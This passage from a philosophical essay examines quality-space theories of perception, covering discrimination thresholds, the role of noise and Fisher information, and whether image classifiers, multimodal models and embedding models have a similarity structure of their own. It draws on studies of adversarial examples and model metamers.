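The philosopher Joshua Gert raises a different problem. Theorists who identify qualities by their perceptual role often hold that a space of qualities preserves the structure of (is homomorphic to) the space of physical properties it helps a creature discriminate. Gert disputes this, largely on empirical grounds. Some of his evidence suggests that the visual system has a limited range of responses, which it reallocates to cover a wider range of stimuli.

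For example, suppose a simplified system has ten possible responses to light. In a dim scene, with intensities from 0 to 100, each response covers 10 units. In a bright scene, with intensities from 0 to 1,000, each covers 100. Greys at 44 and 56 units produce the fifth and sixth responses in the dim scene, but both produce the first response in the bright one. An experimenter who combined the results from both scenes would find 19 distinguishable bands of intensity, ten up to 100 units and nine above. If she inferred a quality for each band, she would attribute 19 qualities to a system with ten responses.

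Rosenthal's rule of testing one individual at one time avoids this mistake. Each scene then has its own space of ten qualities. But he needs a further rule to decide whether a grey at 44 in the dim scene elicits the same quality as a grey at 440 in the bright one. Both produce the fifth response, but discrimination tests within each scene don't involve comparing the two greys. He faced the same problem when comparing a human listener with a bat, and here it arises within a single perceiver.

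Gert's alternative emphasises visual discontinuities, such as the edge where two shades meet. He points out that we detect changes in relative luminance (roughly, how bright one surface is compared with another) much better than changes in absolute luminance. If white paper reflects nine times as much light as the ink on it, it does so in both dim and bright light, so a system that registers the ratio at the edge need not account for the lighting. Gert says his view also gives a simple explanation of why matching is not transitive. Given three greys, each slightly darker than the last, the edges between the first and second and between the second and third may be too faint to register, while the edge between the first and third is strong enough. On this view, we need not suppose that matching greys elicit different qualities. Gert thinks the homomorphism view can explain such cases only with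 an extra empirical hypothesis that has no independent support.

This conflicts with the earlier proposal to avoid misleading edges by presenting stimuli one after the other. On Gert's view, that would remove much of what vision normally uses. But edges cannot fully explain how people tell stimuli apart, because people can also tell a colour from one they remember and distinguish tones played in succession. Gert's objection weakens the inference from the matching relation among stimuli to a separate quality for each place in the space. It leaves the relation itself intact, since an experimenter can still find out which greys a person tells apart.

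### What remains if the sum fails

Even if small differences do not add up to large ones, discrimination still determines which stimuli are neighbours and often which lie between others. Stark and colleagues cite evidence that the shortest paths in perceived colour space follow the same routes as those in the Riemannian space built from small differences, though their lengths differ. Orange could therefore lie between red and yellow in both spaces. *Categorical colour geometry* (2019) notes that some useful colour geometries are based on betweenness and are weaker than a full measure of distance.

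Betweenness supports some comparisons of similarity. If orange is on the shortest path from red to yellow, we can reasonably conclude that red is more like orange than like yellow, because the difference between red and orange is part of the difference between red and yellow. We can't use betweenness to decide whether red is more like turquoise than like forest green, since neither difference contains the other. The number of JNDs from red to each color might still be a good guide if the two numbers are very unequal, but not if they are close.

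Rosenthal can accept much of this, because he identifies each quality by its nearest neighbours and treats similarity as derivative. His reply to the triviality objection also still works, because it relies only on the matching relation. But he can no longer assume that the number of JNDs between two qualities is their degree of similarity.

A theorist who wants degrees of similarity could base them on another capacity, the ability to pick the more different of two stimuli. This relation is no more arbitrary than matching, but it would be harder to measure in animals. A trainer can teach a pigeon to respond to a difference between two colours without deciding how similar they are, but to teach it to choose the more different colour, she has to reward some choices as correct. The human experiments had this problem too, since Stark and colleagues told participants after each trial whether they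 had chosen the right colour.

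## Which responses, which readout and how much noise

The reply to the triviality objection assumes that each perceiver has one matching relation, which an experimenter discovers rather than chooses. But anyone who tests discrimination must decide which responses to record. If she works from internal states instead of behaviour, she must also decide how to turn those states into a response (the readout) and how much random variation, or noise, they contain. If every relation could be made the matching relation by some combination of these decisions, the theorist would be choosing the relation.

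### Similarity from learned responses

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argued that a child must find some stimuli more alike than others before she can learn words. Otherwise, rewarding her for saying "red" to a dozen red things would make her no more likely to say it to a thirteenth red thing than to a blue one. He therefore concluded that children have a quality space before they have language, and proposed estimating its distances from how they learn. Suppose an adult rewards a child for saying "red" to crimson and discourages her from saying it to yellow. If she then says "red" to pink but not to orange, crimson is closer to pink than to orange in her space.

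Quine later turned this idea into the definition of similarity that Clark borrowed, which depends on whether a response learned for one stimulus carries over to another. Hylton and Kemp (2023), in *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine*, explain that this definition doesn't presuppose perceptual similarity, because it groups the stimuli used in the learning by their effects on the sense organs.

A definition of similarity from logic alone would not work. Quine (1969) considers and rejects measuring how similar two things are by counting the sets that contain both. Exactly 32 sets of tones contain any given two of the seven tones, because each of the other five can be in the set or out of it (2⁵ = 32), so every pair of tones would be equally similar. Counting shared properties instead would help only if properties belonged exclusively to things that are significantly alike, and then we would be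 using similarity to define similarity.

Learned responses avoid this problem, but they may conflict. In Quine's example, a child learning "ball" seems to treat a red ball, a yellow ball and a green ball as closer to one another than to a red kerchief. When she is learning "red", she seems to treat the red ball, the red kerchief and a red block as closer to one another than to the green and yellow balls. Quine concluded that we might have to replace a single distance with distances in different respects. Rosenthal rejects Quine's definition partly because he expects such conflicts to be common.

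Rosenthal's own method for animals also relies on training, since a pigeon must be taught a response before it can indicate a difference between two colours. But his method is less vulnerable, because discriminations made with different responses cannot conflict. The response "ball" places the red ball closer to the green ball than to the kerchief, while "red" places it closer to the kerchief, and both cannot be right about a single distance. By contrast, a child who learns to respond differently to the two balls can tell them apart, even if she calls both "ball". Rosenthal accepts any indication of a difference, so he can say that two stimuli match only if no response distinguishes them. An experimenter's choice of response then affects how much of the matching relation she finds, but does not change the relation itself.

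"Any indication" is too broad as it stands. Human skin makes vitamin D in ultraviolet light but not in visible light. If two lamps look and feel the same but only one emits ultraviolet, a blood test could show which lamp a person had sat under, although she could not tell them apart. Rosenthal could count only responses that people can learn to make for a reward, but this might exclude priming, where a hidden colour speeds up a response without the person being able to use it deliberately. Counting all effects on behaviour would keep priming and exclude the vitamin. Some cases would remain unclear, such as changes in pupil size, but they are too few to provide a relation for every pattern.

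Showing that no response distinguishes two stimuli is harder. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red but not at green pecks equally at two shades of red. It may see the difference but ignore it, because it has learned to treat reds alike. To find out, the trainer has to reward it for distinguishing those two shades, but the rewards may create the ability. Quine had the same worry, which he credited to Donald Davidson. He thought we could dismiss it if different children turned out to have much the same space whatever the order of the tests. That check is of limited use to Rosenthal because he expects individuals to differ. A better check is to assign pigeons at random to practise with different colours and then compare the groups. If practice were creating the thresholds, the groups would differ in which colours they could tell apart.

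### Telling everything apart

The more responses we count as discriminating between stimuli, the fewer stimuli match. In the extreme case, no two stimuli match and the quality space loses its structure. Rosenthal compares people making perceptual decisions to measuring devices, and a simple device can illustrate the problem.

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. One such function, SHA-256, produces codes of 256 bits (zeros or ones), and nobody has found two files with the same code. Suppose a device runs SHA-256 on two files that encode tones, then answers "same" if the codes are identical and "different" otherwise. It distinguishes all seven tones without error. Each tone matches only itself, so we could put the tones in any of their 5,040 possible orders without changing a match, and no tone lies between two others. We can learn only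 the number of tones from the matches, and Newman thought that was all we could learn from a purely structural claim. Counting the bits that differ between codes doesn't help either, because even two nearly identical files have codes that differ in about half their bits.

If we order the tones by counting just noticeable differences (JNDs), the order depends on how the experimenter measures physical difference. Suppose each file contains the tone's number in three binary digits, so that tone 0 is 000, tone 3 is 011 and tone 4 is 100. The smallest possible change to a file is one digit, and the device detects it, so tones 0 and 4 are one JND apart. Tones 3 and 4 differ in all three digits, so they are three JNDs apart. If the experimenter measures physical difference by pitch instead, tones 3 and 4 are one JND apart, even though the device responds in the same way as before.

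The device also needs its input to be exactly the same every time a sound is repeated. Stored files meet this condition, and the device can tell all of them apart. If a microphone supplies the sound, however, background noise makes every recording slightly different, so the device outputs "different" even when the same tone plays twice. Its output no longer depends on whether the tones differ, so its sensitivity, d′, is zero.

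### Sorting into fixed kinds

Now suppose that a device only labels tones. It always calls tones 0 and 1 low, tones 2, 3 and 4 middle, and tones 5 and 6 high, and two tones match if they get the same label. Matching is then an equivalence relation, so it divides the tones into groups, and each tone matches all the tones in its own group and no others. Since no series of matches connects one group to another, the distances between groups are undefined. We could also swap the low tones with the high ones without changing any matches. The structure therefore consists only of the group sizes, which are 2, 3 and 2. An experimenter who slowly raises the pitch of a low tone will see its label change to middle and then high, but she is again using the physical order of the tones.

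Making this device less reliable gives it more structure. Suppose its internal estimate of a tone's value varies with a standard deviation of 1, and it outputs "low" whenever the estimate is below 1.5. It then outputs "low" on 93% of trials for tone 0, 69% for tone 1, 31% for tone 2 and 7% for tone 3. Tone 1 is now easier to confuse with tones 0 and 2 than with tone 3. The device's errors show which tones are close together only if it fails on some trials and succeeds on others.

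Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, describe how a readout might remove structure in the brain. They consider groups of cells whose activity overlaps more for more similar colours. If later stages keep only the strongest signal, they argue, the signal for orange will differ as much from the signal for red as from the one for blue. They note that researchers have recently proposed such a "winner-takes-all" process for colour vision. But the argument works only if the same cell wins every time a colour appears. If the activity varies, the cell for red will sometimes win when the person is looking at orange, while the cell for blue hardly ever will. The person's errors would then still place orange closer to red than to blue.

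### How noise sets the distances

A general formula connects noise to discrimination. Suppose a list of numbers, **s**, describes a stimulus, and the stimulus produces an internal response whose average, f(**s**), is also a list of numbers. Each presentation adds bell-curve noise to this average. The noise has a covariance matrix, Σ, a table that gives the variance of each number in the response and how much each pair of numbers varies together. If the stimulus changes by a small amount **Δ**, the average response changes by about J**Δ**, where J, the Jacobian, is a table of the rates at which each part of the average response changes with each part of the stimulus.

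A simple readout gives each number in the response a weight and adds up the results. If **w** is the list of weights, the readout's sensitivity to the change is the difference between its two average totals, divided by the standard deviation of the total:

d′ = **w**ᵀJ**Δ** / √(**w**ᵀΣ**w**)

The weights **w** = Σ⁻¹J**Δ** make d′ as large as possible, and substituting them gives

(d′)² = **Δ**ᵀJᵀΣ⁻¹J**Δ**

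Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, give the matrix in this formula, JᵀΣ⁻¹J, as the Fisher information for noise of this kind.

If the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation σ in every part of the response, d′ is the length of J**Δ** divided by σ. Halving σ doubles d′. As the noise approaches zero, d′ grows without limit for every change that affects the average response. A system without noise, such as the device with the hash function, can therefore detect every difference that changes its response. A change that has no effect on the response is undetectable at any noise level.

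The noise also determines which changes are easier to detect than others. Let M be any table of distances we would like the system to have around a given stimulus, provided that it assigns a positive squared distance to every small change (that is, M is positive-definite). Suppose that every small change in the stimulus affects the average response, which is what it means for J to have full column rank. If the response has as many numbers as the stimulus, we can choose the noise

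Σ = J M⁻¹ Jᵀ

and the formula gives (d′)² = **Δ**ᵀM**Δ**, exactly the distances we wanted. If the response has more numbers than the stimulus, we also add noise in the directions that no small change in the stimulus affects, which makes no difference to the result. So for the same average responses, some choice of noise produces any local distances we like. This holds around one stimulus at a time, because requiring the same noise for all stimuli limits how freely we can choose the distances elsewhere.

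For example, suppose a system responds to light with two numbers, one for hue and one for lightness. Each number rises by 1 when the light changes by one unit in that respect, and each has noise of 1. Let the threshold for discriminating two colours be a d′ of 1. If h and l are the differences in hue and lightness, then (d′)² = h² + l². Colour B differs from colour A by 3 units of hue, and colour C differs from A by 1 unit of lightness, so d′ is 3 for A and B and 1 for A and C. Cutting the noise in the lightness response to 0.1 changes the formula to (d′)² = h² + 100l², which leaves d′ at 3 for A and B but raises it to 10 for A and C.

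| | Noise of 1 in both responses | Noise of 1 for hue, 0.1 for lightness |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable change in hue | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest detectable change in lightness | 1 | 0.1 |
| JNDs from A to B | 3 | 3 |
| JNDs from A to C | 1 | 10 |

Cutting the noise tenfold makes the lightness threshold ten times smaller. By Rosenthal's count of JNDs, A is more like C before the cut and more like B after it, although the average response to each colour stays the same.

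Researchers who apply the formula to computer models usually have to supply the noise themselves. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) used models that always give the same response to the same image, and added noise of equal size in every direction. Feather and colleagues did the same, explaining that their models are deterministic. Their method of comparing models depends on the assumption that the noise is equal in all directions, but not on its overall amount. *JLD* (2026), which uses a Jacobian to measure perceptual distance, gives its Fisher information only for the case where noise of this kind affects the output.

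The noise assumption is reasonable if the aim is to predict which changes people will notice, because experimenters can compare the predictions with human thresholds. If the predictions fail, either the model or the assumed noise is wrong. There is no similar check when the question is what the model itself can tell apart, because assuming ten times less noise in one direction changes the calculated thresholds but not the model's behavior.

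### An animal's own noise

A quality-space theorist can reply that a perceiver's noise is a fact about the perceiver. This reply works well for animals. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* traces the noise in colour vision to variation in how many times nerve cells fire when the same stimulus is repeated. It assumes that the variance of a cell's spike count equals the average count. If a cell fires 100 times on average, the standard deviation is 10, so a change of colour that adds 10 spikes has a d′ of about 1. A cell that fires 25 times on average has a standard deviation of 5, so the same 10 extra spikes give a d′ of about 2. Someone who accepts this model can't set the noise in one direction ten times lower without changing how the cells fire.

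The paper fits the model's 17 adjustable parameters to 96 measured sets of thresholds, so the model is not an independent measurement of anyone's noise. It also treats the cells as varying independently, although cells in the cortex often vary together. But Rosenthal does not need a theory of the noise, because he starts from the perceiver's errors, which already reflect all the noise between the stimulus and the response.

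A listener can also make errors in pressing the keys. Suppose she presses a key at random on one trial in five. If she would otherwise get a pair of tones right 76% of the time, her score falls to about 71%. An experimenter who requires 75% correct would then wrongly count the tones as matching. The rule that two stimuli match only if no response distinguishes them solves this problem, because her spoken answers could still distinguish the tones.

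The noise in an animal also differs between stages of processing. The formula gives the best sensitivity that any readout of a given stage could achieve, and later stages may lose some of the information. In the example of hue and lightness, a readout that uses only the hue response misses every change in lightness, however little noise the lightness response contains. A researcher recording from an animal's eye might therefore distinguish lights that the animal could not.

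Paßler and Doerig offer a way to decide whose readout counts. In 2009, Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger recorded activity in several visual areas and found that the pattern in area V4 fitted the circle of hues best. Paßler and Doerig point out that researchers may be able to read this structure from V4 even if the brain makes no use of it. They require later processes to use the relations among the activity patterns and to influence behaviour in a way that preserves those relations. They add that two areas with the same structure can have different functions, determined only by their connections to the rest of the brain. One could represent colours on red–green and yellow–blue axes, while the other represents emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are.

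This rule suits a theorist who relies on discrimination, because it counts the perceiver's readout instead of the researcher's. But Paßler and Doerig require more than discrimination does. In a honeybee's dance, fewer wiggles indicate closer nectar, but the other bees respond to each dance separately and do not compare dances to work out how far apart two sources are. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Paßler and Doerig conclude that the bees do not use the relations among dances. A matching relation, however, would exist if bees often flew the same distance after similar dances and different distances after dissimilar ones. Their flights would then order the dances even though no bee had compared two of them.

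### The same reply for a program

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so its noise is zero. Its noise and responses are matters of fact too, but these facts provide very little structure. If two inputs match whenever the program gives identical outputs, matching is an equivalence relation, because identity is transitive. Matching therefore sorts the inputs into groups that don't overlap. The hash function produces groups of one, and the labelling device produces larger groups. Computers round numbers, so two slightly different inputs may give the same result, but this also only sorts the inputs into groups.

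More detailed outputs would make the groups smaller but would not order them by similarity. Suppose a program prints 0.81 for one image, 0.82 for a second and 0.95 for a third. It discriminates all three, but the fact that the outputs differ does not make the first two images more similar to each other than to the third. A person reading the numbers will naturally treat 0.81 and 0.82 as close, but she is then relying on similarity among the responses, which is a different relation from discrimination, and deciding how close two numbers must be to count as a match.

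A program can also have a tolerance of its own. For example, a program that searches for duplicate photographs might reduce each one to 64 bits and flag two as duplicates if they differ in at most 10 bits. If photographs A and B differ in 8 bits, B and C differ in another 8, and A and C differ in 16, the program matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The matches overlap as they did for the seven tones, so they can place B between A and C, although the program has no noise. The relation is not arbitrary in Newman's sense, even though a programmer chose the number 10, because the program acts on that number and someone would have to change the program to give it a different matching relation.

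Connecting a program to a camera also makes its input noisy, because the amount of light reaching each part of the sensor varies slightly between pictures. The thresholds then belong to the camera and program together, and the same program may have different thresholds with another camera. Rosenthal can accept this, since he allows an individual's qualities to vary with its condition. A programmer could also add random numbers to the program's internal states. This noise would be as real as the camera's, but the resulting thresholds would belong to the altered program, so we could not use them to determine what the original could discriminate.

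The hardest case is a program that computes finely graded internal states but outputs only a label. Its inputs fall into separate groups if the label counts as the response, but it may tell almost all of them apart if the internal states do. A researcher can get distances that fall between these extremes by assuming noise, choosing a tolerance or training a separate classifier on the internal states, but each method adds something the program lacks. To attribute the distances to the program, she needs to find a later step that uses the gradations, as the photograph finder uses the number of bits that differ.

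## What image classifiers can tell apart

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what is in it. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which work in layers. The picture enters as a long list of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point (pixel). Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, typically replaces negative results with zero, and passes the new list on. The list at a given layer is the picture's internal vector. The last layer gives each possible label a raw score, *z*, and a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities:

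*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

The classifier returns the most probable label. During training, a program adjusts its weights in small steps to make the right labels for a large collection of pictures more probable.

Whether a classifier can tell two pictures apart depends on whether we look at the vectors, the scores or the label. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives these results for four pictures:

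| Picture | Raw scores (panda, gibbon, bus) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | panda |
| B | 6, 4, 1 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | panda |
| C | 5, 0, 3 | 0.876, 0.006, 0.118 | panda |
| D | 3, 5, 0 | 0.118, 0.876, 0.006 | gibbon |

The raw scores differ for all four pictures. The probabilities are the same for A and B, because adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the output of softmax. A, B and C get the same label, and D gets a different one. Each level is computed only from the one before, so a difference lost at one level cannot reappear at a later one.

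If pictures match whenever the classifier gives them the same label, they fall into separate groups, like the labelled tones, and if they match only when their internal vectors are identical, there are almost no matches. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) offers a tolerance between these extremes. It defines a just noticeable difference (JND) for internal vectors as the largest distortion that does not make the network worse at its task. This bases the tolerance on what the network does, but the same vector can be used for several tasks, and the tolerance would presumably be much larger for a classifier with two labels than for one with a thousand.

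Researchers more often measure the distance or angle between two internal vectors, which the network does not compute. Suppose the last internal vector has 2,048 numbers and the classifier has 1,000 labels. Each raw score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers, so the vector can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. Two pictures can therefore be far apart by this measure and still get exactly the same output.

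### Small changes that alter the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. For example, they made the network AlexNet label randomly selected photographs as ostriches. The changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

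The direction of a change mattered much more than its size. One network misread only 1.5% of new handwritten digits. Changes chosen to cause errors, averaging 0.065, made it misread every digit in its training set, but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 made it misread 4.3%. In another test, the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% right.

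Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this by the way weighted sums behave. Suppose a sum has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*. If we change each input by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by

ε × *m* × *n*

A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit picture can record. If every change goes in the direction that raises the weighted sum of the inputs, the sum rises by about 5.9. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the sum typically moves by only about 0.015. To attack a whole network, Goodfellow and his colleagues calculated which direction of change in each input would make the right label less probable, then moved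 every input that way by the same amount. A change the size of that smallest step altered one network's label for a photograph.

Researchers have worked on attacks and defences ever since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes pairs of pictures that look identical to people but get different labels. So if we judge by the labels, a classifier can tell apart two pictures that people can't.

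Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that distance between internal vectors is a flawed measure of how different pictures look. A changed label alone is weak evidence for this, because every classifier has borders between labels, and two nearly identical pictures can fall on opposite sides of one. High confidence in the wrong label is better evidence, because a picture just across a border should get almost equal probabilities for the two labels. One network mislabeled 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the alterations changed pixel values by as much as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people could see them, although they could still read the digits.

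### Different pictures with the same vector

Networks also confuse pictures that people easily tell apart. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a perceiver cannot distinguish, such as different mixtures of wavelengths that look alike. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the internal vector that a photograph produced at one layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same vector. They kept the result only if the network gave both pictures the same label and their vectors were far more alike than those of random pairs of pictures.

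People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did worse with metamers from later layers. With those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise, they were close to chance, while the networks recognised them as well as they did the original photographs. This held for ten networks, five tested with 22 people and five with 21. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Networks trained without labels also gave this result, so labels alone are not the cause.

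The experimenters asked people to recognise the metamers, not to compare them with the photographs. A person can tell two pictures apart by details that do not matter for recognition, and training a network only to recognise objects does not require it to preserve those details. But people who recognise a photograph and see only noise in its metamer can tell the two apart. The network's vectors for the photograph and the metamer are nearly the same but not identical, so if every difference counted, the network would distinguish its own metamers from the photographs.

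Each network also seems to ignore some differences that other networks register. Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers, which would not have happened if that network ignored only what every classifier has to ignore. How well other networks recognised the metamers predicted how well people would. *MAME*, which uses human feedback to search for metamers, relies on the same general idea, that the inputs a system processes as equivalent reveal what it is sensitive to.

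A classifier separates some pictures that people match and matches some that people separate, so its space is neither a finer nor a coarser copy of ours. These two mismatches are partly independent. Training a network on altered pictures made its metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. But among 25 networks trained this way, those that best resisted altered pictures did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

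### Network thresholds tested on people

Altered pictures and metamers both come from a deliberate search for failures. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* tested a more ordinary question, whether a network's sensitivity to small changes predicts what people notice. For a given photograph, its authors used Fisher information to find the change to which a network was most sensitive and the change to which it was least sensitive. If the information is λ₁ for the first change and λ₂ for the second, then

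threshold for the second / threshold for the first = √(λ₁/λ₂)

For example, if λ₁ is 100 times λ₂, people should need ten times as much of the second change to notice it. This ratio doesn't depend on how much noise the researcher assumes. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* explains that Fisher information only limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. The ratio still holds if people fall short of that limit by the same factor for both changes.

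Ten people saw six photographs, each paired with a distorted copy, and chose the image that looked more distorted. The early layers of VGG16, a classifier trained to recognise objects, predicted people's thresholds for noticing distortion better than its later layers did. People generally found the "least noticeable" changes produced from later layers easier to see than those from early layers.

A second test, with 19 people, compared models that the researchers had fitted to ratings of distorted pictures. One was a network with 436,908 parameters, and another was a model of early vision with 12. The network predicted ratings of new pictures slightly better (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.82), but the small model predicted detection thresholds substantially better. A model can therefore accurately predict how bad a distortion looks to people without accurately predicting which distortions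 they can detect.

Networks also differ in what they detect. In their work on principal distortions, Feather and colleagues computed the small image changes that best separate a group of networks. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured parts of a picture, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth parts. This difference held across 100 photographs and in three copies of each network trained from different random starting weights, so it seems to come from the networks' design. Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds for these changes.

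### What training adds

An untrained network with random weights can already tell most pictures apart. Suppose a layer has *k* units and each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/*k*. Before the layer replaces negative values with zero, the squared distance between the vectors for two pictures equals, on average, the squared distance between the pictures themselves. The standard deviation across different sets of weights is √(2/*k*) of that average, or about 4.5% with 1,000 units. Replacing negative values with zero distorts the distances, but similar pictures still tend to get similar vectors.

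Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, included this control in a comparison with human judgements. People saw a small piece of a picture and chose which of two altered versions was closer to it. The team then checked how often the distances computed from a network gave the same answer. These are the averages over six sets of pictures:

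| Method | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 50% |
| Distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Trained AlexNet | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

The trained network beat random choice by 18.9 percentage points and the untrained one by 14.3, about three-quarters as much. Training was crucial, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, because the untrained network did hardly better than comparing pixels. Training closed nearly half the gap between the untrained network and a person, although comparing pixels already gave most of the agreement. Whether the training used labels mattered little, since several networks trained without them did about as well.

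The experiment also tested discrimination directly. People saw an original and an altered version for one second each and said whether they were the same. The methods that best predicted relative similarity also best predicted which pairs people would confuse, with a correlation of 0.928 across methods.

With random weights, a change of lighting and a change of shape have about the same effect if they alter the pixels by the same amount. Training enlarges the effect of some differences and shrinks that of others, which may be why later layers produce such strange metamers. But training does not seem to give each number in the vector a meaning of its own. Szegedy and colleagues found that the pictures lying farthest along a random direction had just as much in common as those that produced the highest value for a single unit. This fits a theory that identifies qualities by their relations,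 since rotating all the vectors together would change the individual numbers while leaving the distances between vectors the same.

The untrained network is less favorable to a theory that bases similarity on discrimination capacity. Its similarity order is approximately that of the pixels, so it depends mainly on how the file format encodes the picture.

### How close the thresholds are now

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, put 45 image models through nine tests based on experiments with people. One test compared each model's vector for a plain grey field with its vector for the same field with a faint striped patch. The lowest contrast at which people can see the stripes depends on the stripes' width. If a model had human thresholds, its two vectors would differ by the same amount at each of these threshold contrasts.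 This was not true of any of the models, and some showed no difference for most patterns near the human threshold.

Agreement was better for masking, in which a strong pattern makes a faint one harder to see, and two models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, roughly matched people. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because training pictures contain many patterns on top of other patterns but few barely visible ones on plain backgrounds. Even these results depended on choices that favoured agreement. The researchers used whichever of several distance measures was most consistent with human data. They also modified the networks to accept finer gradations than ordinary 8-bit pictures contain, because the rounding in such pictures is often larger than a human threshold. A network that receives ordinary files therefore cannot detect some differences that people can see.

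The evidence on colour is harder to interpret. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 networks with 18 reference colours. For each reference colour, a standard formula gave the region of colours that people would confuse with it. The researchers sampled 250 colours inside this region and 250 outside, then selected the 250 of these 500 that a network placed closest to the reference. The network's score was the number of colours in both the human region and its selection, divided by the number in at least one of them. The best network scored about 0.22, which the researchers interpreted as weak agreement.

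But 250 colours chosen at random would share about 125 with the human region and score 125/375, or 0.33. Choosing the colours nearest to the reference on the colour diagram would score at least 0.6, because the sampling circle was twice as wide as the region at its longest. All 50 networks could have preferred colours outside the region, but that would be surprising. Such low scores may instead mean that the test did not work as described, so they are poor evidence of how far networks are from human colour vision.

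*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested models that take both pictures and text. People's thresholds for noticing a change were lower than those of the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 26% for distortions such as blur, 89% for content added to a picture and 41% for changes in three-dimensional viewpoint. Google has since replaced that model.

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) measured how well a model could tell which of two charts showed a stronger correlation. The model's thresholds, at 75% correct, closely followed human ones, and like people it detected smaller differences when the correlations were high. The method works without adding noise to the model because many different charts can have the same correlation, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same pair can still be right on only 75% of pairs. But the resulting threshold applies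 to differences in correlation across many charts, not to the difference between any two particular images.

### An alien quality space or none

Classifiers meet the counterfactual condition. A trained network's weights determine a vector, a set of scores and a label for every possible picture, including ones nobody has made. The searches for altered pictures and metamers depended on this, since the researchers had to calculate how the output would change if they changed the pixels. They could not have done so with a tape of recorded answers. So once we choose a level and a rule for counting two results as the same, the network has a definite matching relation that covers new pictures.

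The network may have a quality space even though this relation differs from ours. Bats and humans can hear different sounds, but nobody concludes from this that one of them has no auditory qualities. Agreement with people would not show that a network has a quality space either. The 12-number model of early vision predicted human thresholds better than VGG16 did, but that is little reason to think it more likely to sense anything.

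A more serious doubt is that a classifier may have no similarity relation of its own. Its labels do not order individual pictures by similarity. We could rank pictures by the smallest change that would alter their label, but we would measure that change in pixels, so we would be using physical similarity again. A classifier's mistakes can order kinds of objects. If it labels many pandas as gibbons but hardly any as buses, pandas are closer to gibbons than to buses in that ordering. But on Berger and Rosenthal's account, we perceive kinds of objects through concepts as well as qualities, so the ordering looks more like a space of concepts than a quality space.

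The internal vectors are a better candidate for an alien quality space, because their differences are graded and later layers respond to them. A small change in the vector usually makes a small change in the scores, even when the label stays the same. A program that keeps only the label discards these gradations, but one that sends a photograph to a human checker whenever the top two probabilities are within 0.1 of each other uses some of them. The same trained network could therefore be part of a system that only sorts pictures into groups or of one that makes some use of how similar they are.

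## Whether embedding and language models tell anything apart

An embedding model turns an input, such as a word or a picture, into a vector and does nothing further. Whoever uses the model compares the vectors afterwards, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u**·**v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

where **u**·**v** is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |**u**| is the length of **u**. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. A classifier has later layers that use its internal vectors, but no part of an embedding model uses the vector it outputs. It is therefore unclear whether the model discriminates anything, or whether only the program or person comparing the vectors does.

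### Three words and a threshold

Suppose an embedding model represents the words "red", "orange" and "yellow" as two-dimensional vectors at angles of 0°, 20° and 50°. A search program treats two words as equivalent if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold that the user can adjust.

| Threshold | Red and orange (0.94) | Orange and yellow (0.87) | Red and yellow (0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | differ | differ | differ |
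| 0.90 | match | differ | differ |
| 0.80 | match | match | differ |
| 0.60 | match | match | match |

Orange falls between red and yellow only at the 0.80 threshold, where it matches both and they do not match each other. But moving the threshold produces four of the eight possible matching relations among three words. No threshold, for example, makes red match yellow without also matching orange. The vectors limit which relations the program can have, just as the listener's hearing limited the possible relations when the experimenter changed the success rate.

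The matching relation belongs to the program as a whole, because the user can change it without changing the model. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 makes orange and yellow match. The model is like an ear, which determines much of what a listener can tell apart but does not tell tones apart by itself. If the program only displays the scores and a person decides what matches, the person does the discriminating, as she would if she read two thermometers.

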